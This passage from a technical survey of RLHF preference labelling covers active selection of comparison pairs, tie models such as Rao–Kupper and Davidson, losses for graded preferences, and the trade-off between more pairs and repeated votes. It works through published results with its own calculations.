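4. If the list contains several responses, it draws two of them and requests a comparison. At first it draws them with equal probability. Once its estimate of the accumulated regret passes a limit proportional to √T, where T is the number of rounds, it favours the responses that currently look best.

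Suppose some of the remaining functions rank A first, others rank B first, and none ranks C or D first. AURORA may send A and B to raters for comparison, but it never sends C and D, however close those two are.

The analysis assumes a minimum gap Δ between the best response and any other. If a remaining function ranks the wrong response first, it must misjudge some reward gap by at least Δ. Errors that large can't survive many comparisons. How many depends on the complexity of the set of functions, d, which is roughly the longest series of comparisons in which the earlier answers still leave the next one open. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of responses, the guarantees are

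total regret ≤ min(√T, d/Δ) and number of queries ≤ min(T, d²/Δ²).

Regret here is a total over all rounds, and it includes the shortfall of both responses drawn. For d = 10 and T = 20,000:

| Minimum gap Δ | Regret bound | Query bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 625 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 141 (the √T limit) | 20,000 (every round) |

Halving Δ doubles the regret bound and quadruples the query bound until the limits in T apply. These growth rates can't be used as query budgets, because the full query bound also contains A³, which is 64 for four responses.

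Sekhari and colleagues prove that no method whose regret stays within the order of √(AT) on every problem can do much better as Δ shrinks. For each such method, there is a problem with Δ = √(A/T) on which it needs about A/Δ² queries, which equals T. With four responses (A) and 10,000 rounds (T), Δ is 0.02. Even establishing that two responses are this close takes on the order of 1/Δ² votes, so the method has to query raters in a fixed share of all rounds. The lower bound matches AURORA's guarantee in Δ and T, but not in the number of responses.

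AURORA remains theoretical because nobody can list all the parameter settings of a neural network that fit a set of labels, and the paper leaves practical versions to future work.

### A threshold on uncertainty

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, replaced the list of candidates with a single number. Their algorithm, APPO, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. It describes each pair by the difference between the two responses' features, z, and calculates

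uncertainty = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

where Σ adds up the products zzᵀ over all pairs labelled so far, plus a small constant. If raters have already labelled n pairs with the same feature difference of 1, the uncertainty is about 1/√n. With a threshold of 0.1, APPO stops asking about such pairs after about 100 labels, whether the votes split 50–50 or 90–10. It therefore doesn't go on buying labels for a pair that people can't separate.

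In each round, APPO draws one response at random. It then finds the response with the highest optimistic score, which is the estimated reward gap over the random response plus a bonus for uncertainty. If the pair's uncertainty is below a threshold, APPO uses the pair without a label. Otherwise, it redraws the first response from its current policy, requests a comparison and updates the policy.

APPO's regret bound is d²/Δ and its query bound is d²/Δ², with no factor for the number of responses. Ji and colleagues present this as an improvement on AURORA, but the two algorithms' regrets are defined differently. APPO's counts only the first response, on the grounds that users pick the one they prefer. If it also counted the second, random response, the total would keep growing with every round. Unlike AURORA, APPO also requires the value of Δ in advance to set its threshold.

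The practical version, ADPO, trains a language model with DPO and, unlike APPO, measures uncertainty by the size of the reward gap that the model itself predicts. If the gap is at least 1.5, which corresponds to a win probability of 82%, ADPO uses the model's own choice as the label. Otherwise it requests one. (The formula in the paper reverses the inequality, but the text and the query counts fit this rule.) A predicted gap near zero can mean either missing data or a real near-tie, so ADPO keeps requesting labels for near-ties. It also accepts the model's confident mistakes without checking them. The guarantees for APPO don't cover ADPO, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge.

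They tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 62,000 labelled pairs, revealing a pair's stored label when the algorithm selected that pair for labelling. The score is the average over the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and avoiding common falsehoods.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 57.29 |
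| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without the model's own labels (best of three thresholds) | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO beat DPO trained on all the labels by 0.35 points while using about half as many. But DPO also lost almost nothing when it used only 35,700 labels, so the second half of this dataset added little under either method. When ADPO skipped high-confidence pairs instead of training on its own labels for them, it averaged lower than DPO stopped early, despite using more labels. The gain therefore seems to come from training on the model's own labels, not from choosing better pairs for raters.

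ADPO's higher average than DPO comes from one test, TruthfulQA, where it scored 3.6 points higher. On the other five tests, it averaged 0.3 points lower. The threshold of 1.5 was the best of four the researchers compared on the same benchmark, and a threshold of 1.0 gave an average of 58.1. None of the six tests measures whether people prefer the model's responses.

### What one near-tied prompt does to the guarantee

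Both theoretical guarantees depend on the smallest gap over all prompts. Suppose the best response leads by 0.5 on 9,999 prompts and by 0.005 on one. That one prompt lowers Δ by a factor of 100 and raises the bound d²/Δ² by a factor of 10,000, even though choosing the wrong response there loses only 0.005. APPO's definition of Δ excludes exact ties, so the prompt would not affect the bound if its two responses were equally good.

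Sekhari and colleagues also give a guarantee for AURORA without a minimum gap. For any cutoff ε, the query bound is T_ε² + d²/ε², ignoring constants and the number of responses, where T_ε is the number of rounds whose gap is ε or less. The algorithm doesn't have to know ε. In 10,000 rounds, one near-tied prompt adds 1 to the bound, but a hundred add 10,000, which is as many queries as there are rounds. The bound therefore stays useful with a few near-ties, but it guarantees no savings in queries if 1% of the prompts are near-tied.

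Under the margin condition, where a higher α means fewer near-ties, the best choice of ε makes regret grow as T^(1 − α) and the number of queries grow as T^(2 − 2α). At α = ½, these rates are √T and T, the same as without the condition. The bound improves only when α is above ½, which is unlikely for open-ended text.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing how much loss to tolerate. In APPO's proof, the response chosen without a label loses at most 2cΓ, where Γ is the threshold and c is the multiplier on the uncertainty bonus. Ji and colleagues set Γ low enough that 2cΓ is less than Δ, and since no loss can lie between 0 and Δ, the loss must be zero. A developer who accepts a loss of up to 0.1 on each unlabeled prompt can set 2cΓ = 0.1 instead. The query bound then depends on 0.1 rather than on the closest pair in the dataset.

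### Selecting for information

AURORA and APPO work with whatever prompt comes next, but a developer building a training set can also choose the prompts. Das and colleagues designed their algorithm, APO, for this case. It finds the most uncertain pair for each prompt, then sends raters the most uncertain of these pairs. Its measure of uncertainty is like APPO's but also accounts for how lopsided each labelled pair was. The loss on the worst prompt falls as 1/√T.

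Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, had already proved the same rate for a method that picks the most uncertain prompts but draws one of the two responses at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response nearly always loses, so raters' labels provide little information. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models, since most random text is gibberish, and adapt their method to address it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, match APO's rate with much less computation. Their method's running time grows in proportion to the number of labels, while APO's grows roughly with the square of that number.

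Das and colleagues tested a simplified APO on film reviews, using the small language model GPT-2 and replacing raters with a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on 250 selected pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs, but the classifier always picked the more positive text, so the labels contained no random choices. In a second test, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they deliberately built a difficult pool in which 56% of pairs had rewards that differed by less than 1, compared with 43% in the data it came from. The model trained with APO beat the one trained on random pairs on 60% of prompts, according to the same reward model used to build the pool. This shows an advantage where many pairs are close, but it may be smaller on an ordinary pool.

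Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules directly. The most successful, D-optimal design, picks the batch that does most to narrow the range of plausible feature weights. Each pair contributes the Fisher information of a vote, p(1 − p), multiplied by the square of the feature difference. Invented numbers show why both factors matter:

| Pair | Size of the feature difference | Win probability | Information |
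|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same answer | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| Two good answers in different styles | 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| A good answer and a weaker one | 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| A good answer and gibberish | 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

A near-tie is informative only if the responses differ in several ways that offset each other. Comparing two wordings of the same answer gives the model almost no information, even though each has a win probability of exactly one half.

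In each round of the experiments, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. They used each rule to select between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs, and existing reward models supplied the labels. They tested the new reward model on how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt. Reward models learned fastest and most steadily when the pairs were chosen by D-optimal design or a version of it that takes earlier labels into account, with three language models and two datasets. The competing rules included picking the pairs with a predicted win probability closest to one half or those with the largest predicted gap. The D-optimal rules also worked better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining.

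The experiments involved no people, so they don't show what happens with pairs on which groups of raters disagree. D-optimal design would strongly favor the two replies to the woman whose dog has died, because they differ greatly and p is one half. The version that accounts for earlier labels would switch to other pairs once it had enough labels, but a rule based only on how close predictions are to one half would keep choosing such pairs.

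### Selecting for clear or easy pairs

Other researchers recommend almost the opposite. *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to any pair for which even one source of scores shows a small reward gap. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) warns against difficult pairs. It trains reference models on parts of the dataset, measures their DPO loss on held-out pairs, and trains the final model on the easier half of the data.

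Loss on unseen pairs reflects several kinds of difficulty. A wrong label on a clear pair produces a higher loss than a correctly predicted tie, but a correct label can too if it records an unusual preference the model has not learned. Dropping high-loss pairs therefore removes wrong labels first, but it also removes valid exceptions, which may be what the model most needs to learn.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that much of the conflict comes from two meanings of "margin". The explicit margin is the gap according to a separate reward model. The implicit margin is the gap according to the language model in training. Earlier work had reported gains from choosing pairs with large explicit margins and also from choosing pairs with small implicit ones. Huang and colleagues combine the two:

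alignment potential = size of the explicit margin − size of the implicit margin

| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | A clear preference the model hasn't learned |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 | A clear preference it has learned |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A near-tie it treats as one |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | The model and the label contradict each other |
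| 0.2 | 3 | −2.8 | A near-tie on which the model is overconfident |

Alignment potential is designed to give a low score to pairs on which the reward model and the language model favor different answers. In one real pair, the reward model's margin was 6.2 in favor of the wrong answer, and the language model's was 5.5 in favor of the right one. Subtracting the signed margins would have given the pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average, but its alignment potential was only 0.7. However, the measure also skips near-ties on which the language model is overconfident, and these pairs could correct an unfounded preference, such as one for longer answers.

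In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on the roughly 24,000 pairs (40% of the dataset) with the highest alignment potential. Training on these pairs rather than a random 40% raised the models' scores by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended answers. In another experiment, training on 30,000 selected pairs gave better results than training on about 60,000 ordinary ones. Some of the selected pairs came from newly generated prompts, so the smaller set wasn't simply half of the larger one.

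The gains varied with the training method. When the researchers added 10,000 pairs to the smaller model's training data, selected and ordinary pairs gave nearly the same Arena-Hard score under DPO (35.4 and 35.0). Under SimPO, a variant of DPO, selected pairs gave a score of 34.6 and ordinary pairs gave 28.5. The measure also has a weighting parameter that the developer must tune.

### Why the advice conflicts

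The two groups of studies select pairs at different stages. D-optimal design chooses pairs before anyone has labelled them. Alignment potential requires an explicit margin for every candidate pair, and in the experiments a reward model provided these margins at little cost. If raters had to provide them, the developer would pay to label every pair and then discard most of the labels. Selecting for clear margins can therefore save training time, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of human labels.

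The two studies also had different aims. Shen and colleagues wanted a reward model that ranks responses correctly, and close comparisons between distinct responses help to measure how much each feature matters. Huang and colleagues wanted to train a better language model on fixed labels that always mark the higher-scoring response as preferred. With such labels, DPO keeps raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, even when the two are almost equally good. Near-ties therefore do more harm than they would if the labels recorded the share of raters who preferred each response.

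Some of the conflict between advice to choose small margins and advice to choose large ones is only apparent. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes several methods that favour small margins because ambiguous comparisons are supposed to carry a stronger signal. If the margin is the model's own, these methods select both real near-ties and clear preferences that the model hasn't learned yet. Of these, only the clear preferences fit the advice to choose large explicit margins. *Less is More* reports that the two kinds of margin are only weakly correlated, so pairs with similar model margins can have very different explicit margins.

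### A selection rule

No published experiment has tested a complete rule for choosing pairs using human raters and repeated votes. The evidence so far supports the following procedure, but its numbers are starting points.

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current language model, and consider mainly the pairs that could contain the best one.
2. Score the pairs with four or more reward models trained on different subsets of the labels.
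3. Skip a pair if the models agree on the winner, or if they all predict a gap smaller than the loss the developer is willing to accept.
4. From the remaining pairs, choose a varied batch, for example by D-optimal design, with more weight on prompts that users send often or where mistakes are costly. Retrain after each batch.
5. Stop buying votes on a type of pair once the models agree that its average gap is small, even if raters still split.
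6. Spend about 10% of the labels on pairs chosen at random, and use them only for checking.

Step 3 can fail because reward models share mistakes. *Less is More* found a strong correlation between the margins from language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, so agreement between similar models is weak evidence that they are right. Only the random pairs in step 6 reveal errors that the models make with high confidence. With 500 random pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

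Selection can also make a bias worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when a language model supplies the labels, errors that cancel over the ordinary mix of pairs may no longer cancel over actively chosen ones. Suppose a judge overrates lists by 0.3 on coding prompts and underrates them by 0.3 on cooking prompts. The errors cancel in an even mix, but if 80% of the selected pairs are about coding, the reward model learns an average bonus for lists of about 0.18. The same could happen with human raters who share a bias.

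| Sign that selection is failing | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree on barely half of the selected pairs, but much more often on random ones | The rule is finding pairs that people can't separate | Select by disagreement between models, not by predictions near one half |
| The models still disagree after many labels on similar pairs | The features don't capture what raters respond to | Improve the reward model before buying more labels |
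| Raters often contradict the models on random pairs that the rule would have skipped | The models share a confident mistake | Send more of these pairs to raters and stop using the model's own labels |
| Most selected pairs come from one topic or differ mainly in length | The batch is too narrow, and a bias may no longer cancel | Set quotas by topic and length |
| A reward model trained on as many random pairs does equally well on new random pairs | Selection adds nothing | Return to random sampling |

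## Asking for the label: ties, degrees of preference and repeated votes

After choosing the pairs, the developer decides which answers raters can give. The usual format is forced choice, where the rater must pick a winner. The developer can also allow ties, ask how much better the winner is, or collect several votes on each pair. Each format needs its own training loss, and the choice of format affects how many labels the reward model needs.

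### What a forced choice hides

Anthropic's HH-RLHF data has no tie option, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives examples of pairs in it that ten reward models could barely separate on average. In one pair, the user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The preferred response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The average predicted gap between them was 0.003.

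Two standard models add ties to Bradley–Terry. Write g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, a threshold θ of at least 1 sets how readily raters declare a tie:

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θe^r(B)) = σ(g − log θ)

P(B wins) = e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + θe^r(A)) = σ(−g − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The formulas describe a rater who perceives the gap with random error and calls a tie if the perceived gap is within log θ of zero. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the model becomes Bradley–Terry.

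In the Davidson model, from 1970, a parameter ν plays the same role:

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / D and P(tie) = νe^((r(A) + r(B))/2) / D,

where D = e^r(A) + e^r(B) + νe^((r(A) + r(B))/2).

Here the odds of A winning rather than B are e^g, however common ties are. For both models, the training loss is the negative log probability of the rater's answer, whether a win or a tie.

Suppose raters follow the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 5 and the true gap is 1. They prefer A 35% of the time, prefer B 7% of the time, and see a tie 58% of the time. If they have to choose and break ties at random, A gets 64% of the votes. Bradley–Terry then learns a gap of log(0.642/0.358), or 0.58. With θ = 2, it learns 0.90. The table compares this with what Bradley–Terry learns if raters can declare ties and the developer discards them.

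| Raters' behaviour (true gap 1) | Ties when responses are equal | A wins / tie / B wins | Gap learned with random picks | Gap learned without the ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 33% | 58 / 27 / 16 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 5 | 67% | 35 / 58 / 7 | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 33% | 51 / 31 / 19 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Davidson, ν = 4 | 67% | 26 / 64 / 10 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

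Discarding ties is harmless if raters follow Davidson's model, but if they follow Rao and Kupper's, it exaggerates the gap between the two responses. A developer with real tie votes can check which model better predicts held-out votes.

Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that this shrinkage persists even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that raters who see a tie choose at random. If raters go with the slight difference they perceive instead, A wins σ(1), or 73%, of the forced choices in the Rao–Kupper example, and Bradley–Terry learns the correct gap of 1. The bias therefore comes from random guessing, which raters don't necessarily do when forced to choose.

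The shrinkage doesn't change which response ranks first, but it shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so the developer can't fully cancel it by lowering β, the strength of the KL penalty. At θ = 5, very small gaps shrink to 56% of their true size, while a gap of 3 shrinks to 2.15, or 72%. A gap of 3 then looks 3.7 times as large as a gap of 1, which distorts how the trained model trades reward against drift.

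### What a tie option saves

Guessing also adds noise. Near a tie, it multiplies the number of votes needed by

1 / (share of votes that would not be ties).

If raters who see a tie guess when forced to choose, forced choice needs 1.5 times as many votes as a format with a tie option when a third of raters see a tie, and three times as many when two thirds do. If those raters follow a slight perceived difference instead of guessing, the two formats are about equally informative, so a tie option has little downside.

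The developer can avoid this noise without a tie model by recording a tie as half a win for each response, as Cohere did for known ties. On average, half-wins produce the same 64% share as random guesses, so the reward model still learns a gap of 0.58 in the example, but with fewer votes. A tie model that describes the raters correctly can also remove the shrinkage.

For existing datasets without ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction. At each training step, they treat the reward model's current gap as already shrunk, calculate the larger gap that would have produced it, and use that larger gap in the log-loss. This seems to correct in the wrong direction. The loss is lowest when the gap inside it matches the recorded votes, at 0.58 in the example, so the reward model's own gap ends up even smaller, at about 0.33. Recovering the true gap of 1 would require shrinking the model's gap before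 putting it into the loss.

The correction nevertheless raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 53% to 60% for a 160-million-parameter model. A model that fit the data perfectly would rank the responses in the same order with or without the correction, so the gain probably comes from something else, such as faster learning during the single pass over the data. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version to ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

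Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels, so they used two language models to find ties in more than 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, so at most about 2% of the pairs were labelled as ties. The researchers still trained with θ = 5, although with that value the preference model predicts ties 19% of the time even at a reward gap of 3.

Their tie loss had its clearest advantage over ordinary DPO when every training pair was a tie, but this doesn't show that a model learns anything useful from ties alone. DPO measures rewards relative to the starting model, so the reward gap between any two responses is zero before training. Zero is already the ideal gap for a tie, and the gradient of the tie loss is zero there. The test therefore compared a model that received no training signal with one that learned to prefer arbitrary winners, which shows only that forced labels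 on ties can do harm.

### Weak labelers with ties against experts without them

*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) reports that indistinguishable pairs are common even in standard benchmarks, and that small language models allowed to declare ties provide better training labels than large language models or human experts forced to choose. The method also sorts ties into pairs where both responses are good and pairs where both are bad. A comparison cannot make this distinction, because two equally good answers have the same reward gap as two equally bad ones.

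A simple calculation shows when the main claim could hold. Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters favour some feature, such as a direct opening. The feature clearly helps in some pairs and makes no difference in the others, which are ties. An expert who must always choose a winner is right on 95% of the clear pairs and guesses on the ties. A small labeler recognizes every tie but makes more mistakes than the expert on the clear pairs. The table shows how accurate the small labeler must be on the clear pairs for its labels to be as useful as the expert's.

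| Share of ties | Accuracy the small labeler needs on clear pairs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 70% |

So the claim is plausible for a dataset with many ties, but the comparison changes both the labeler and the format. If the expert could also declare ties, the small labeler would need 95% accuracy to match the expert's performance, whatever the share of ties. The result would then support giving experts a tie option rather than replacing them.

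The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that a labeler declares a tie only when the responses are equally good. A small model may violate the first assumption by consistently favouring long answers. It may violate the second by declaring a tie because it can't tell which of two drug doses is safe, even though an expert is most useful on such a pair. A developer should therefore separate "equally good" from the "unsure" option that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. A half-win is a reasonable label for "equally good", but "unsure" gives no information about the size of the gap between the responses.

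### Turning strength into a loss

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares the main ways to train on ratings of preference strength. In the table, d is the winner's score minus the loser's. The last column shows the score gap that training with each loss would produce if raters split 90–10 on a pair and all rated their preferred response "significantly better".

| Method | Loss | Values, from strongest to weakest | Gap learned |
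|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(d) | None | 2.2 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | 5.1 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 | 2.2 |
| Soft label | −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d) | q = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 1.8 |
| Ordinal | −log[σ(upper − d) − σ(lower − d)] | Thresholds learned from data | Depends on the thresholds |

The same votes produce score gaps between 1.8 and 5.1, depending on numbers the developer picks by hand. A margin widens the gap. Scaling leaves the gap for this pair unchanged but triples the pair's influence on what the model learns elsewhere.

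Meta used margins for Llama 2 so that the reward model would score clearly different responses further apart. It dropped them for Llama 3 because, according to its technical report, they helped less as the preference data grew. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, also found only a small benefit. They had GPT-4 grade the strength of preferences in HH-RLHF, and margins based on these grades raised a reward model's test accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%.

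Llama 3's raters graded the strength of their preferences. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report that Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same label in training and discarded the "slightly better" and "marginally better" labels. They consider this a waste of labels that Meta had paid for.

### When finer labels help

Liu, Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a number between 0 and 1 and use it as a soft label. They assume only that this number, averaged over raters, equals the share of people who prefer the first response. To make this more likely, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that response.

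For example, suppose 80% of raters choose A over B when they must pick one. Scoring A as 1 and B as 0 gives labels with an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. If ties are allowed and scored as 0.5, and 60% of raters choose A while 40% answer "tie", the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. Forced choice therefore needs about 2.7 times as many labels to estimate the average equally well.

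This works only if raters use the middle option in the right way. If 80% firmly prefer A and 20% firmly prefer B, nobody declares a tie and the variance stays at 0.16. The theorem allows for this because it proves only that finer labels are never worse than binary ones under the assumption. The assumption can also fail. In the Rao–Kupper example with θ = 5, raters who follow slight differences choose A 73% of the time when forced to choose, but their average answer falls to 0.64 when they can declare a tie.

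The experiments used the favourable kind of label. The researchers took win probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model and turned them into labels by choosing at random between the two nearest options on each scale. They trained two small models on these labels, five times for each format, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
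| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option. On new pairs from the training dataset, the formats differed by less than one percentage point, so finer labels mainly helped the models generalize to other kinds of pairs.

A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed between 0% and 75% ties, but fell below chance for both models when every pair was a tie. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that some ties improve learning. However, they didn't train on the smaller sets of clear pairs without the ties, so a quarter of the clear pairs may have been enough to reach the same accuracy.

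The evidence that ties prevent overconfidence is stronger. Without ties, the Gemma model's average log-loss against the known probabilities was 6.5, far worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50–50 every time. With 25% ties, it was 0.6. The Llama model's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Ties seem to stop a model from inflating gaps without limit.

### Learning what the grades mean

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that tie models such as Rao and Kupper's add a parameter to tune and are hard to extend to finer scales. *Beyond Binary Preferences* largely answers both objections. Its ordinal loss divides the range of possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each grade of preference, and learns the boundaries together with the rewards. If the only options are "A", "tie" and "B" and the boundaries are symmetric, this is the Rao–Kupper model, with boundaries at ±log θ.

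Learning the boundaries requires a penalty on their size. Otherwise, once the model fits every label, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the rewards and boundaries together.

The benefit over hand-picked values is inconsistent. The researchers trained three language models on two datasets and evaluated each on two benchmarks, giving 12 comparisons. The symmetric ordinal loss had the highest average score in 7 of them. Its largest lead was on RewardBench with Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2, where it scored 0.843, compared with 0.802 for margins, 0.757 for scaling and 0.722 for soft labels. With the same dataset, scaling was best for Mistral and soft labels were best for Zephyr.

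The paper also reports that the ordinal model's errors were 87% smaller than a standard Bradley–Terry model's, with the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs falling from 3.8 to 0.5. This comparison is unreliable because the penalty on the boundaries also holds down the scale of the rewards. The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, and it fell by 35%, from 433 to 282.

The earlier result with half of the labels random comes from a larger test of this method, in which the researchers also moved labels up or down by one grade.

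| Share of labels changed | Random grade: RewardBench | Random grade: RM-Bench | Moved one grade: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 | 0.846 |

The paper's claim that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline holds on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 0.039. That drop could be chance, because each result comes from a single training run and such runs seem to vary by about as much. In the last column, the score was 0.808 with 75% of labels moved and 0.846 with all of them moved. The fall with 50% random labels is harder to attribute to chance.

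Moving every label by one grade did no measurable harm. Such a change can turn a weak preference into a tie or a tie into a weak preference, but it never reverses the winner. Apparently the reward model's ranking accuracy depends on labels that show which response won and roughly how clearly, and the exact grade adds little.

### Comparing the strength of two preferences

Raters may also use the grades differently. One person's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better", even when they agree on the winner. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) avoids grades by asking which preference is clearer, A over B or C over D. The two pairs can come from different prompts.

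The loss uses the gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(d(stronger) − d(weaker))

The program treats d(weaker) as a fixed number at each step. Otherwise, it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The DPO version also limits the size of the margin and calculates it from a slowly changing copy of the model, because the loss was unstable without these changes.

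They tested the idea on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's scores to decide which preferences were stronger. Results depended on how they built the comparisons. When each preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, their method, used with a 3-billion-parameter model, beat the next best method by about 8 percentage points in accuracy on test pairs. It also beat a method that received the true margins. But it gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost it on strong ones, which is a poor trade for a developer who cares about regret.

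When Chittepu and colleagues drew pairs of preferences at random, strong preferences appeared more often in the stronger position. Accuracy was lower, but the model's gaps matched the true ones better, and its overall RewardBench score was higher than any baseline's. They report that this version also improves the quality of generated responses.

The labelling effort is harder to judge. The default setup uses two of these comparisons for every ordinary preference, and a rater has to keep four responses in mind for each comparison. Labels derived from existing scores don't show how quickly or consistently people can make these comparisons.

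### More pairs or more votes

With a budget of 3,000 votes, a developer can label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. If k of n raters prefer A, the loss that uses all the votes is

−(k/n) log σ(s(A) − s(B)) − (1 − k/n) log σ(s(B) − s(A)).

When a reward model trains on all three votes, a 2–1 split pulls the reward gap towards 0.69, whereas a majority label records the pair simply as a win. Near a tie, the majority label from three votes carries only as much information as about 2.25 single votes, so training on it loses about a quarter of the information.

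Even with all the votes kept, new pairs are usually the better purchase. Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters prefer direct openings, and that they do 55% of the time on average. Other differences between the responses matter too, so the direct opening wins 85% of votes on half of the pairs and 25% on the other half. Three votes on one pair mostly repeat the same information about those other differences. The value of the votes falls by a factor of

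1 + (votes per pair − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same pair, here 0.36. The factor is 1.73, so 3,000 votes on 1,000 pairs are worth about 1,740 votes on separate pairs. If the pairs differed only in their openings, ρ would be zero and the two plans would be equally good.

Collecting repeated votes on each pair is better than collecting single votes on more pairs when pairs are expensive. In this example, three votes per pair give more information for the money than one if preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times the price of a vote. That is unlikely when a language model writes both responses, but it could happen if a doctor has to write each prompt or check the responses first.

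Repeated votes are also better for test data. If p = 0.84 on every pair, a perfect reward model agrees with 84% of single votes but with 93% of three-vote majorities, so its measured accuracy is closer to the truth. A developer who wants to learn how divided raters are, or to find the right winner on a particular high-stakes pair, needs repeated votes.

When only the majority of three votes matters, the developer can stop once two raters agree. With p = 0.84, this takes an average of 2.27 votes per pair instead of three and always gives the same winner. The developer should not use this rule on the random sample that measures ambiguity, because the third vote would be missing for every pair on which the first two raters agreed.

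For most projects, a sensible use of 3,000 votes is to label 2,000 pairs once and another 200 random pairs five times. The second group is large enough for the vote counts described earlier, and the developer can also train on its votes after setting aside some pairs for testing.

### Wording and rater training

The question labelers are asked can change their labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by having people compare short paths through a grid-world game. Everyone was first taught the game's rewards, so the researchers knew what each choice should be under different assumptions about how people judge a path.

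People's choices fit the sum of rewards along the path slightly better when they were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to make people judge how far each path fell short of the best decisions, but its effect was not statistically significant. In another version of the game, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted people towards a different one.

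Training had larger effects. People taught to calculate either the sum of rewards or the shortfall from the best decisions followed their rule more closely than an untrained group did. In a new game, only the simpler rule, adding up rewards, still had a significant effect on their choices. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation tired people out.

More consistent labels didn't always produce a better reward function. Training people to add up rewards made their choices more predictable, but in the original game, the reward function learned from their choices was worse than the one learned from the untrained group's. Some choices that follow the adding rule perfectly may not contain enough information to recover the rewards.

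These results come from groups of only 9 or 10 people, and, as in the earlier grid-world study, the difference between the rules disappears for single responses to a prompt. The results still give developers a reason to test a new instruction before adopting it. For example, developers can randomly assign raters to the old or new wording and have both groups label the same pairs, including some with known answers. If agreement rises but accuracy on the known pairs doesn't, the new wording may only have led raters to use the same shortcut.

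### Response time

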